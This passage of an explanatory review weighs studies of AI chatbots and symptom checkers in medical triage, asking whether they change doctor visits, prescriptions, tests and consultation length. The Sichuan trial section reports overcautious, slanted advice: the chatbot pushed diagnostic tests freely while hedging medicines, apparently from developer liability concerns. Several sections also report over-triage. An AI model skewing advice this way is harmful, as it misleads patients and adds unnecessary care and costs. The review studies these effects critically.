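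When the correct response was to request more information, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5%. The most common error was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away, which happened 35% of the time without the instruction and 42% with it. More information might have shown that some of those patients needed only rest and others an ambulance.

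In the paper's example, someone writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, told the person to lie down and drink water, listed over a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and only then asked whether the room was spinning and whether they had eaten. The advice is medically reasonable, but a dizzy person has to read all of it to find the questions whose answers would determine what to do.

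Without the instruction, the models erred in different directions. Gemini Flash Lite recommended professional care in 64% of the steps that did not yet call for it, and failed to recommend it in 7% of those that did. The corresponding figures were 7% and 79% for Gemini Pro, and 43% and 23% for GPT-5.5. The instruction made GPT-5.5 more cautious, cutting missed care to 6% but raising premature or unnecessary recommendations to 57%. A short instruction that a developer adds and users never see could therefore change how many people a chatbot sends to a doctor.

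Some of these figures may overstate the errors. The researchers limited answers to about 225 words, which may have cut off the recommendation in some longer answers. They also used GPT-5.5 to help build the cases and to classify every answer. Two human reviewers checked 120 of its classifications and agreed with 95% and 85% of them. Some of the 11 models were already more than a year old when the test came out in 2026, and developers have since released newer ones.

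Evidence from real users suggests that chatbots diagnose more accurately when they ask questions first. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. Four versions interviewed the user or required a minimum number of exchanges, while the fifth let the user lead. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the versions that drew out more information were more likely to include that diagnosis in their list of five possible causes. The study did not assess advice on the level of care, so it cannot show whether better questions would also reduce over-triage.

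### When people use the chatbots themselves

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how laypeople fare when they question an LLM themselves. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked which service they would need, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Three doctors had revised the ten scenarios until all three agreed on the right service. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most in this last group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

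When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right service 56% of the time (65% for GPT-4o). People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their answers and chose the right service in fewer than 45%. The control group chose the right service just as often as the people using the models and named relevant conditions more often.

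Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models' answers included a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they usually included wrong ones too, and users were not good at choosing among them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, only the first had called it the worst headache they had ever had.

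Researchers at the University of Würzburg have found that people describe their symptoms in less detail when writing to an AI. If they are right, a chatbot that does well on complete written cases will have less information when a patient uses it.

Participants in all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. Chatbot users did not choose significantly more urgent care than the control group, who used their usual sources, although GPT-4o's users leaned slightly towards more urgent care. Bean and colleagues still recommend watching for a rise in unnecessary demand.

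OpenAI told Riddle that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since fixed some of the problems. All three models are out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions. But higher scores on vignettes would not be enough to show that users now do better. The researchers also repeated the test with language models playing the patients, which is cheaper than using people. These simulated patients chose the right service 57% of the time, and their results in each scenario only weakly predicted those of real people.

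### Advice that moves people up or down

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded what each person chose before and after getting advice, whereas the study by Bean and colleagues compared groups without recording initial choices. In March 2024, the researchers showed each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 cases, based on descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see advice from Ada or ChatGPT and asked them to choose again.

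| Correct choices | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada improved people's decisions, but ChatGPT did not. Neither tool produced a statistically significant gain in emergency cases, so the main difference was in the self-care cases, which did not need a doctor. About one in seven participants recognised this before getting advice, a share that nearly tripled with Ada and halved with ChatGPT.

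Most people kept their first choice, 73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT. Ada's advice shifted people towards less urgent care overall, with 48 moving to a less urgent level and 32 to a more urgent one. ChatGPT's advice had the opposite effect, with 11 moving down and 39 moving up. Some of these moves were between the emergency department and a doctor, so they would not have changed the number of visits.

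The researchers also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the tools. Their comments suggest how a chatbot can lead people to see a doctor without recommending it. Some participants could not reconcile the long list of possible causes with what they already believed, so they chose to see a doctor. One had been fairly sure the symptoms were not urgent until ChatGPT listed the most serious diagnoses first.

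This experiment favours the tools in one respect, because the researchers entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the result, so participants couldn't leave out important details, as Bean's often did. It also compared one of the best-performing symptom checkers with a version of ChatGPT that is now more than two years old. The comparison shows that a symptom checker can lead people to choose self-care when it is appropriate, at least in written cases, but not that symptom checkers in general do this better than today's chatbots.

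### What the scores imply for the number of visits

The case for expecting extra visits is strongest when a tool rarely advises self-care. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the home-care cases without objective data. If it did the same for 1,000 people with minor illnesses, 200 of whom planned to see a doctor, it would tell only about nine of those 200 to stay at home, preventing about nine visits at most. It would also tell about 762 of the other 800 to seek care. If 5% of those 762 did so, there would be 38 extra visits, and if 30% did, there would be 229. Even if all nine planners cancelled, total visits would rise if more than about one in 80 of the 762 followed the advice.

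That calculation extrapolates a long way from four scenarios and an early version of one product. It also assumes that people who planned to seek care cancel only when a tool tells them to stay at home, but some may find a reply reassuring enough to wait. Ada moved more people towards less urgent care than towards more urgent care, and Gemini Pro was far more likely to miss needed care than to recommend care too soon, so the results do not support a general claim that AI triage tools increase demand. The direction of the effect depends on which tool people use, how its developers have instructed it and how much users tell it. Vignettes cannot show how many people would follow the advice when they are ill themselves.

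## Randomised trials with patients in hospitals and clinics

Written cases don't involve real patients, so some researchers have given symptom checkers and chatbots to patients and followed what happened next. In randomised trials, researchers choose at random who gets the tool. Most of these trials recruited people who had already booked an appointment or walked into an emergency department.

### A chatbot offered before the appointment

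The largest of these trials took place at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Chen and colleagues worked with the hospital and a start-up to offer patients a health chatbot, built on a general-purpose language model, right after they booked appointments online. Patients at the hospital book directly with specialists, without a family doctor to advise them first, and the average consultation lasts about nine minutes.

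The researchers randomised twice. They first assigned 117 of the 179 outpatient doctors to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group. Then, for each online appointment with an exposed doctor, they randomised whether the patient received a link to the chatbot. Comparing patients of the same doctor shows the effect of offering the chatbot. The unexposed group allowed the researchers to check whether seeing patients who had used the chatbot changed how exposed doctors treated their other patients. It did not, since patients without the link had similar outcomes whichever group their doctor was in.

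The experiment covered 12,498 appointments with exposed doctors, of which 11,666 took place. Patients missed about 6.6% of appointments, and the rate was similar with and without the chatbot. Chen and colleagues therefore found no sign that the chatbot put people off seeing a doctor.

This was a weak test of whether patients would use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor, though. The patients had already booked and paid, on average 25 hours before the visit. They had a link to the chatbot for 5,828 completed visits but used it before only 998 of them (17.1%). In the London waiting-room study, about 5% of patients said Ada had changed their minds in favour of self-care. If 5% of the chatbot's users in Sichuan had cancelled, attendance would have fallen by about 0.9 percentage points, which is roughly the margin of error for two groups of this size.

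### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The chatbot had a clearer effect on what happened during the visit. On average, 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a diagnostic test. The table shows how offering the chatbot changed these and other outcomes, in percentage points, and the researchers' estimates for patients who used it.

| Share of visits with | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect on users |
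|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Another visit within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

Spending on medicines fell by nearly 7 yuan per visit and spending on tests rose by about 6 yuan, although the rise was not statistically significant. Total spending did not change significantly. Spending on medicines would have less room to fall at a hospital where doctors already prescribe less.

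The drop in return visits is the result most relevant to demand for care, but it was only marginally significant, and not even that when the researchers allowed for similarities among patients of the same doctor. The records also cover only this hospital, so a dissatisfied patient who went elsewhere would count as not returning.

Chen and colleagues followed up the same patients from October to December 2025. Those who had received the single offer of a chatbot made slightly fewer visits than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, a marginally significant difference.

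### Advice that favoured tests over medicines

The chatbot's advice was consistent with the changes in treatment. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify its advice to patients. When the chatbot mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. About nine in ten mentions of either treatment came with a warning, for example about side effects. The chatbot usually raised these subjects itself. For example, it brought up tests in 58.2% of its replies, compared with 8.5% of patients' messages.

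The researchers attribute this pattern to the developers' concern about liability described earlier. To see whether other chatbots behave similarly, they sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of the mentions of tests, but the equivalent share for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that a neutral reading of the medical evidence would not vary so much between developers.

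Their argument is stronger for medicines than for tests. The models differ little on tests, and a cautious doctor who had not examined the patient might also suggest a test before a drug. Warning people about antibiotics is also sound medicine in a country where doctors are known to overprescribe them.

The experiment also cannot prove that the slant in the advice caused the change in treatment, because the researchers randomised access to the chatbot and not what it said. There is some support for that explanation. The effects were larger among doctors who said they welcomed patients' own medical knowledge and largely absent among those who stressed their authority, as one would expect if patients were asking for tests and questioning prescriptions. But receptive doctors might also have responded to a clearer account of the symptoms, which the chatbot could have helped patients give regardless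 of what it said about tests.

### From the offer to the people who used it

The middle column of the table gives intention-to-treat estimates, which compare all visits for which patients had a link to the chatbot with all visits for which they did not. The link group includes the 83% of its visits where nobody opened the chatbot beforehand. Comparing users with non-users would undo the benefit of randomising, because users were younger and more often male, employed and new to the hospital.

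To estimate the effect on users, the researchers assume that a link had no effect on people who ignored it. The offer lowered the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 points, which is about 268 of the 5,828 visits. If all 268 were among the 998 visits before which the patient used the chatbot, the fall for users was 268 / 998, or 27 points. Dividing the effect of the offer by the share who took it up gives the same answer:

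4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27

For tests, the same division gives 16 points instead of 2.7, and for return visits it gives 7 instead of 1.2. The estimated effects on users are therefore nearly six times as large as the estimated effects of the offer, although the paper's text gives the ratio as "roughly five times".

The assumption may not hold exactly. The hospital also sent patients a separate message encouraging them to use the tool. Chen's preregistered plan (*Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, 2025) was to also prompt patients with the link to learn about their condition and prepare for the visit, so some patients may have ignored the link and looked up their symptoms elsewhere. If they accounted for just one of the 4.6 points, the effect on users would be 3.6 / 0.171, or 21 points instead of 27.

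An effect of 27 points is also surprisingly large for such short conversations. The logs contain 1,192 exchanges for 956 visits, so the patient sent only one message in at least three-quarters of visits. Most users who answered a survey said they had told the doctor about the chatbot, which may have increased its influence. Still, the 4.6-point figure is safer, and it is more useful to a hospital that plans to send out a similar link and expects most patients to ignore it.

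### Satisfaction, trust and anxiety

Patients with the link seemed somewhat less satisfied with their visits. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 83.3% of them were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of other patients. Fewer of them also intended to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5%, compared with 90%). Only 13% of patients responded, and those with the link responded less often, so these differences may partly reflect who chose to answer. Hospital records showed no meaningful difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

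The doctors had a different impression of the conversations. About 25% of exposed doctors said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19% of unexposed doctors, but they too thought their patients were less likely to follow advice. Only 171 doctors answered, so these comparisons are rough.

Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2025) tested the symptom checker Ada for similar effects in a Berlin trial, reported in *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they enrolled 442 adults at two hospital emergency departments and an out-of-hours practice. These patients had come without a referral, and a triage nurse had rated their problems as less urgent. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use Ada on a tablet before seeing the doctor, who received a printout of the result. The others waited as usual.

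The main outcome was patients' satisfaction with their interaction with the doctor, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the 363 patients with usable answers, the average was 78.5 with Ada and 80.8 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 5 points would matter to patients. The margin of error runs from 6.3 points worse with Ada to 1.1 points better, so an improvement large enough to matter is unlikely, but a decline that large is still possible.

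Of the Ada users asked, 40% nevertheless said it had improved the interaction with the doctor, and 2% said it had made it worse. Since the comparison with the other group showed no improvement, studies that only ask users whether a tool helped them may overstate its benefit.

Schmieding and colleagues also asked patients to rate their anxiety from 0 to 100. The average rating fell by only 1.7 points after they used Ada, but about 35% of patients became more anxious, including 18% whose rating rose by more than 5 points. Another 26% saw their rating fall by more than 5 points. The control group gave no rating at this stage, so some of these changes may have come from sitting in a waiting room rather than from Ada.

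After seeing the doctor, 21% of the Ada group and 20% of the control group rated their anxiety higher than at the start. This comparison is randomised, but by then both groups had seen a doctor who could reassure them. Someone who gets an alarming result at home may wait days for that reassurance. The trial also excluded people who had already used a symptom checker for the same complaint. These people may include some of those most prone to repeated checking.

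The trial's evidence on trust is weaker. Doctors reported that a patient had questioned their authority in 2 of 188 cases with Ada and 4 of 184 without. Such challenges are too rare to reveal a small change in trust, and a patient can doubt a doctor without saying so.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had patients at a Boston clinic talk to a Google chatbot, with a doctor watching, up to five days before a booked visit. The study was not randomised and had no comparison group. The published version covers 98 patients, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. A doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because the chatbot had mentioned a possible cancer and made the patient anxious.

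### Shorter consultations

The load on a health system depends on the length of visits as well as their number. Chen's registered plan listed visit length as a primary outcome, but the paper's main results do not include it. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured it in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Their chatbot, PreA, asks about symptoms and medical history, then writes a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

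A trial of PreA included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients were randomly assigned to use PreA on their own, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist without it. Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes for patients who had used it alone, a reduction of 29%. Help from staff made no significant difference.

Specialists also spent about 15 seconds reading the report, compared with 4 seconds reading the note of age and sex they received for each patient in the control group. Including reading time, the specialist's time per patient fell from 4.48 minutes to 3.39. At that rate, a hospital's specialists could handle about 32% more visits, new or repeat, in the same total time.

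Patients talked to PreA for about 3.5 minutes, which raised their total time, including the consultation, from 4.41 minutes to 6.65. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) describes the saving as partly a transfer of effort from doctors to patients, and adds that shortening such brief consultations is not obviously good for patients. The trial did not measure repeat visits, later use of care or harm, so it cannot show whether the time saved at the first visit led to more work afterwards.

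Tao and colleagues also report that specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. However, the participating doctors were not chosen at random, and the time saved seems barely large enough to explain the gap. Each specialist saw an average of about 12 PreA users during the whole trial. Saving 1.09 minutes on each comes to less than 14 minutes, enough for about three more patients. If those 12 patients came over more than one shift, most of the difference must have another cause, such as faster doctors being more willing to join.

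Unlike the patients in Sichuan, those who used PreA rated their visits higher than the control group did. They rated ease of communication 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44. Basu points out that patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have influenced their answers. Another difference between the trials is that PreA gave the specialist a report, whereas the Sichuan chatbot gave advice to the patient, who could then arrive with expectations that the doctor knew nothing about. Doctors in Berlin had access to Ada's printout but reported looking at it in only 60% of cases.

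The two Chinese trials also differ on tests. Chen and colleagues estimate that using a chatbot raises the share of visits with a test by 16 percentage points. Tao and colleagues compared the specialists' notes and found no significant difference between the groups in what was written about diagnosis, tests or treatment. An increase like the one Chen and colleagues estimate might have shown up in those notes, but many had missing entries, and comparing notes measures testing less directly than counting tests.

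### People who had not yet sought care

All the patients in these studies had already sought care. In the simple model set out earlier, *s* was 1, so the tools could not create a first visit that nobody had planned. They could also do little to prevent one, particularly in Berlin, where patients were already in the waiting room. These trials can therefore show how a tool changes a visit, including its tests, prescriptions and length, but not whether the tool changes the number of people who come. Schmieding and colleagues also state this limit.

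Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, recruited 2,113 people outside hospitals, from towns and villages in 11 Chinese provinces. But everyone in the trial used the chatbot, and the two groups differed only in whether they also got short lessons on how to use it. The researchers wanted a usual-care group but could not arrange one, partly because there were too few primary care doctors. The lessons improved the conversations, but the results include no information about visits.

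Researchers were studying whether advice at home changes doctor visits before chatbots were available. *Interventions to Influence Consulting and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections* (Andrews, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed nine studies that tried to change how often parents took children with coughs and colds to a doctor. All nine used written material such as a booklet. In one, 54% of parents who had received the material said they would consult a doctor if the child had a similar illness again, compared with 76% of other parents. The difference is large, but it is in parents' intentions rather than their actual visits.

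British researchers later put such advice on a website called the Internet Doctor. Users of this early symptom checker answered questions about cough, sore throat, fever or a runny nose and received advice either to look after themselves or to contact a health service. In *Evaluation of a Web-based Intervention Providing Tailored Advice for Self-management*, Yardley, Joseph and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 714 people with cold or flu symptoms, mostly students, to either the interactive site or a single page of standard advice. Four weeks later, 11.6% of those given the interactive site and 17.6% of those given the single page said they had contacted a health service.

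Only 214 of the 714 people answered the final questionnaire, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Those who dropped out early had been less confident about managing their symptoms. Both groups also received advice, so the study could not compare the website with no website.

The main trial avoided several of these problems. In *Primary care randomised controlled trial of a tailored interactive website*, Little, Stuart and colleagues (2016) invited 43,769 adults registered with 35 practices in southern England, and 3,044 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to the Internet Doctor website and had the rest wait until the trial was over. People joined whether or not they were ill, and the researchers asked them every month whether they had had a respiratory infection and what they had done about it. This design captures both visits the website prevented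 and visits it caused.

A *Correction* (2017) gave new figures after the researchers found that they had left out one month of answers. People with access to the website saw a doctor for 16.3% of their infections, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They contacted NHS Direct, the national telephone advice line at the time, for 2.5% of infections, compared with 1.3%. The extra calls are consistent with the website's instructions, which told people with moderately severe symptoms to call the advice line first.

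Both differences were statistically significant, but medical records do not clearly confirm the fall in visits. Among people who reported an infection, the practices recorded a consultation for 13.0% of the website group and 13.9% of the control group. The margin of error runs from about 30% fewer people consulting to 21% more, so the records are consistent with either the reported fall or no fall.

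The self-reports may make the website look more effective than it was. Its users knew that it had advised them to manage mild infections at home, so some may have been reluctant to admit seeing a doctor. Little and colleagues reply that such reluctance would not explain why the same people reported more calls to NHS Direct.

The second reason is uneven dropout. About 35% of the website group did not complete the follow-up questionnaire, compared with 25% of the control group. In both groups, the people who dropped out had seen a doctor about respiratory infections more often in the previous year. Losing more of these frequent patients from the website group would make the website look better than it was. The researchers adjusted for earlier visits, which should remove part of this bias, and they saw little sign of it in their data.

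The trial found no evidence that the website kept seriously ill people at home. Among people who reported an infection, one in the website group and eight in the control group went into hospital within 24 weeks, but these numbers are too small to show a benefit. The website group had about half a day more of moderately bad symptoms per infection. Little and colleagues suspect the cause was the website's advice to take ibuprofen, which an earlier trial had linked to longer illness.

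If the self-reports are right, they also limit the possible values of the two fractions in the model. Without the website, people saw a doctor for about 20% of infections, so *s* was about 0.2. A fall of 3.6 points means that the website prevented at least 18% of the visits people would otherwise have made, even if it sent nobody extra to the doctor. If it also persuaded 5% of those who would not otherwise have gone, it must have prevented about 38%. Visits can therefore fall even when most users had no plan to see a doctor, provided that the tool rarely sends those people to one.

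The Internet Doctor's designers wanted to help people manage minor infections at home, and the volunteers who tested it were 57 years old on average. General chatbots may behave differently. In a trial like Little's, a chatbot as cautious about a sore throat as ChatGPT Health was at its launch could well increase visits instead of reducing them.

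## Following users from their plans to their visits

Few symptom checkers have gone through a trial like Little's. Most evidence on people who use one at home comes from a cheaper design, in which users serve as their own comparison. Users first enter what they plan to do about their symptoms, such as see a GP or wait. They then answer the tool's questions, read its advice and enter their plan again. In the better studies, researchers also check medical records to see where each person went.

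This design covers people who are ill and deciding for themselves. Users give their second plan only minutes after their first, so the illness has hardly changed, but they may be repeating the advice they have just read. A visit is firmer evidence than a stated plan, but without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell how much of the change from plan to visit came from the advice rather than the course of the illness.

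Plans are also poor predictors of visits. The most thorough study of this kind, ESSENCE, followed users of Ada in Portugal. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) compared what those users did with what they had planned before and after reading Ada's advice. Among people with a definite plan, 47% followed the plan they stated before the advice, and the same share followed the plan they stated after it. Studies that record only users' plans therefore provide little evidence about visits.

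### Plans before and after the advice

The best-known early study, *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019), looks like strong evidence that symptom checkers reduce demand. It analysed 158,083 sessions on Buoy, a free American symptom checker, from March to December 2018. Among users who stated a definite plan both before and after using it, 32% switched to less urgent care, 4% switched to more urgent care, and the rest kept the same level of urgency. The share of users unsure what to do fell from 34% to 21%.

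But Buoy let users choose self-treatment or "watch and wait" only when it asked the second time, after giving its advice. Someone who had always meant to wait might have first picked primary care for lack of a better option, and would then have counted as moving to less urgent care. Nobody could be recorded as moving up from self-treatment or waiting, because nobody could start there. Some of the fall in urgency may therefore come from the questionnaire.

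The sessions with both answers were also only 12% of all Buoy sessions in that period. Low response is a common problem with this design. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* used data on about 3 million users of Symptomate, a free symptom checker from Infermedica, but it reports only what they planned to do before they got the advice, because too few people answered the question that came after it.

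Infermedica also sells its software to insurers and health services, where nurses often use it while talking to callers. Gellert, Galvão and colleagues studied such a service at Médis, a Portuguese health insurer, in *Impact of Integrated Virtual and Live Nurse Triage on Patient Care Seeking* (2024). According to Infermedica's one-page summary of that paper, *How Can Combining Virtual and Live Nurse Triage Improve Healthcare Efficiency?* (2024), callers changed their plans in 22.8% of 54,587 encounters, and 62.2% of the changes were towards less urgent care. About 14% of callers therefore switched to less urgent care and 9% to more urgent care. The nurses may have persuaded many of them, so the result does not apply to an app that people use alone. Cotte and colleagues add that the researchers checked behaviour only through outpatient bookings, which leaves out everyone who chose self-care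 or the emergency department.

Healthdirect, Australia's national health advice service, uses the same software on its website and its nurse helpline. Infermedica advertises that it "diverted 55% of ER calls to less acute settings". According to Cotte and colleagues, the service directed 55% of the people who planned an emergency visit to a less urgent option, but nobody checked whether they took it.

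Healthdirect and Infermedica published a larger evaluation in 2026. The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds* reports that it covered 1,552,592 encounters between April 2023 and March 2025. The share of people planning to go to an emergency department in person fell from 36.7% to 24.6%, which Healthdirect's chief executive described as a drop of 33%. The number of people planning to go fell by only 12%, from 119,414 to 105,349. These figures are consistent only if the total group grew from about 325,000 people to about 428,000. Most of the fall in the percentage therefore comes from dividing by a larger group.

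A bigger change took place among the 670,502 people who had been unsure where to go. Almost all of them had a plan by the end, while the number of people planning non-urgent care, such as a GP appointment, rose by about 490,000. The unsure callers' answers don't show what they would have done without the service, so it is unclear whether it mainly relieved emergency departments or mainly sent people to GPs who would otherwise have waited at home.

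Healthdirect Australia's *Research shows Healthdirect is transforming how Australians access healthcare* (2026) goes further and describes the helpline as redirecting 62% of consumers away from emergency departments in 2025. The researchers also estimated that matching Victoria, where plans for emergency visits fell most, would prevent 19,286 unnecessary emergency visits a year in the rest of the country. That estimate treats every changed plan as a changed visit, although the researchers cautioned, according to The Medical Republic, that people may not do what they say. Actual visits can be checked in Australia, where a 2017 study by Gibson and colleagues, listed among Healthdirect Australia's publications, linked telephone triage to emergency department attendance.

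### Early attempts to find out what users did

The simplest way to learn what people did is to ask them later. Meyer, Giardina and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, surveyed American users of the Isabel symptom checker within six months of use. Of the 26 who had been advised to go to an emergency department, 14 went. With so few people, the true share who follow this advice could plausibly be from about 35% to 71%.

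About 70% of respondents saw a physician after using Isabel, but Meyer and colleagues did not ask what they would have done without it. The respondents were also unusual users, since two-thirds had a chronic condition and 60% believed that a doctor had once missed their diagnosis or got it wrong. Those who believed this were much more likely than the others to see a doctor afterwards (80%, compared with 55%). Some respondents wrote that they now made fewer visits, but only 69 people answered that question.

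Medical records avoid errors of memory. Gellert, Garber and colleagues (2024) used them in *Using AI-based virtual triage to improve acuity-level alignment of patient care seeking* to trace 8,088 sessions at Reliant Medical Group, a network of Massachusetts clinics that had put Infermedica's software in its patient portal. Seven of the paper's 11 authors worked for Infermedica.

| Level of care | Planned before the advice | Received |
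|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 2,818 (34.8%) | 2,157 (26.7%) |
| Message or telephone call | 1,392 (17.2%) | 2,935 (36.3%) |
| In-person or video visit | 3,819 (47.2%) | 2,804 (34.7%) |
| Emergency department | 59 (0.7%) | 192 (2.4%) |

The clinics had about 1,000 fewer in-person and video visits than patients had planned, but about 1,500 more messages and calls. In total, 661 more people contacted a clinician than had planned to. Whether this saved the clinics any work depends on how long staff spent on each message and call. Gellert and colleagues emphasise that about a quarter of patients had no contact with the care team, but more than a third had planned to have none before they opened the tool.

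### ESSENCE: from Ada's advice to the clinic

ESSENCE took place at CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network, which had built Ada into its patient app. The app invited 33,746 people to take part between November 2023 and October 2024. Of these, 16,159 completed the assessment, 4,812 then answered the question about their plans, and 1,470 enrolled. CUF told participants not to use the tool in an emergency.

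Participants first said what they planned to do and answered Ada's questions. They then read a report with possible conditions and advice on where to go, and stated their plan again. The app showed them buttons for next steps, such as booking a video consultation or a same-day appointment, only after they had restated their plan.

Cotte and colleagues searched CUF's records for any contact in the next 14 days. They emailed a survey to people with no such contact, asking whether they had gone elsewhere or stayed at home. They learned what 721 participants did, 529 from the records and 192 from the survey. The other 749 had not visited CUF and did not reply.

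The table's middle columns compare the plans that 1,338 people stated before and after the advice. The last two columns compare first plans with eventual care among the 717 people whose plan and care are both known.

| Level of care | Plan before (1,338) | Plan after (1,338) | Plan before (717) | Care received (717) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 9.4% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Specialist | 53.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 29.8% |
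| Primary care doctor | 17.8% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Unsure | 12.6% | 5.0% | 13.0% | – |

Ada's advice did not appear to reduce demand at the planning stage. A third of participants changed their answer, slightly more than in the experiment by Kopka and colleagues. The share planning to see a clinician rose from 80% to 88%, mainly because people who had been unsure decided to go. Among people with a definite plan both before and after the advice, 126 changed to more urgent care and 110 to less urgent care.

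Many people who had planned to see a specialist saw a primary care doctor instead, which probably cost less and left specialists free to see other patients.

Home care did not increase. Among the people traced, 55 had planned to manage at home and 49 did. Only nine of those 49 had planned to, while the other 40 had planned something else or been unsure. Ada had recommended self-care or a pharmacist to only 12% of all participants.

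### Emergency visits that people had not planned

The paper's summary highlights the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 of whom went somewhere less urgent. CUF doctors could judge 29 of those 37 decisions and thought 27 of the patients had been right to avoid the emergency department. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had advised both to seek emergency care, so the problem was that they didn't follow its advice.

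But another 93 people went to an emergency department without having planned to, so the total rose from 96 planned visits to 152 actual ones. The paper's discussion refers to "reduced specialist and emergency visits", but only specialist visits fell. The figure of 37 counts only people who planned an emergency visit and didn't make one, so it doesn't measure the change in the total.

Missing data are unlikely to account for the whole increase. The assumption most favourable to the tool is that none of the 749 untraced participants went to an emergency department. The 152 who did go would then make up 10.3% of everyone enrolled, slightly more than the 9.4% who had planned to go.

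Ada did not necessarily cause the extra visits. Some illnesses get worse within two weeks, and some people who fall ill on a Saturday evening have few alternatives to the emergency department. CUF's in-person primary care closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays and stays closed on Sundays, leaving patients only video consultations and the emergency department. Ada had recommended emergency care before only 39 of the 132 emergency visits that the doctors assessed, and had given less urgent advice before the rest.

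Many of the people who had not planned an emergency visit may have needed one. The doctors judged 95 of the 132 visits (72%) appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had not planned to go. For a seriously ill patient who had meant to wait for a specialist, an unplanned trip to hospital could be the best result the tool can achieve.

However, the standard for "appropriate" was generous. The doctors considered 55 visits clinically justified and counted another 40 as appropriate because the patient received tests, treatment or admission that only the hospital could provide. A doctor may order a test partly because the patient is already there. If only the clinically justified visits are counted, 42% were appropriate.

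Of the 95 appropriate visits, 63 followed less urgent advice from Ada, which could mean that Ada under-triaged some of those patients. But some patients may have got worse after using the app, and some visits may count as appropriate only because of the tests done. *Appropriateness and Utility of a Clinical Decision Support System*, a companion preprint about the same participants, reports no under-triage. The treating doctors considered Ada's advice inappropriate in 8.7% of cases, always because it was too cautious. This finding is based on 163 surveys from doctors who took part in the study, too few to rule out an uncommon but dangerous error.

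Cotte and colleagues looked for harm in another way. Among 207 people who moved to less urgent care than they had planned, five later needed emergency care, compared with 13 return visits among the 132 people who had gone straight to the emergency department. This comparison is weak evidence of safety, because people who go straight to the emergency department are probably sicker. At most 37 of the 207 had planned an emergency visit, and most of the rest had swapped a specialist for a primary care doctor. CUF's records also miss many admissions, because private hospitals require a large deposit and patients often go to public ones instead.

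### Better choices, and what may have caused them

The strongest result in ESSENCE compares the care patients planned and received with the care doctors judged they had needed. Three senior CUF doctors read the notes of 385 visits outside the emergency department and decided which level of care each patient had needed, without knowing what the patient had planned or what Ada had advised. By their judgement, 30.0% of plans were appropriate before the advice and 35.3% after it, and the care patients received was appropriate in 64.4% of cases.

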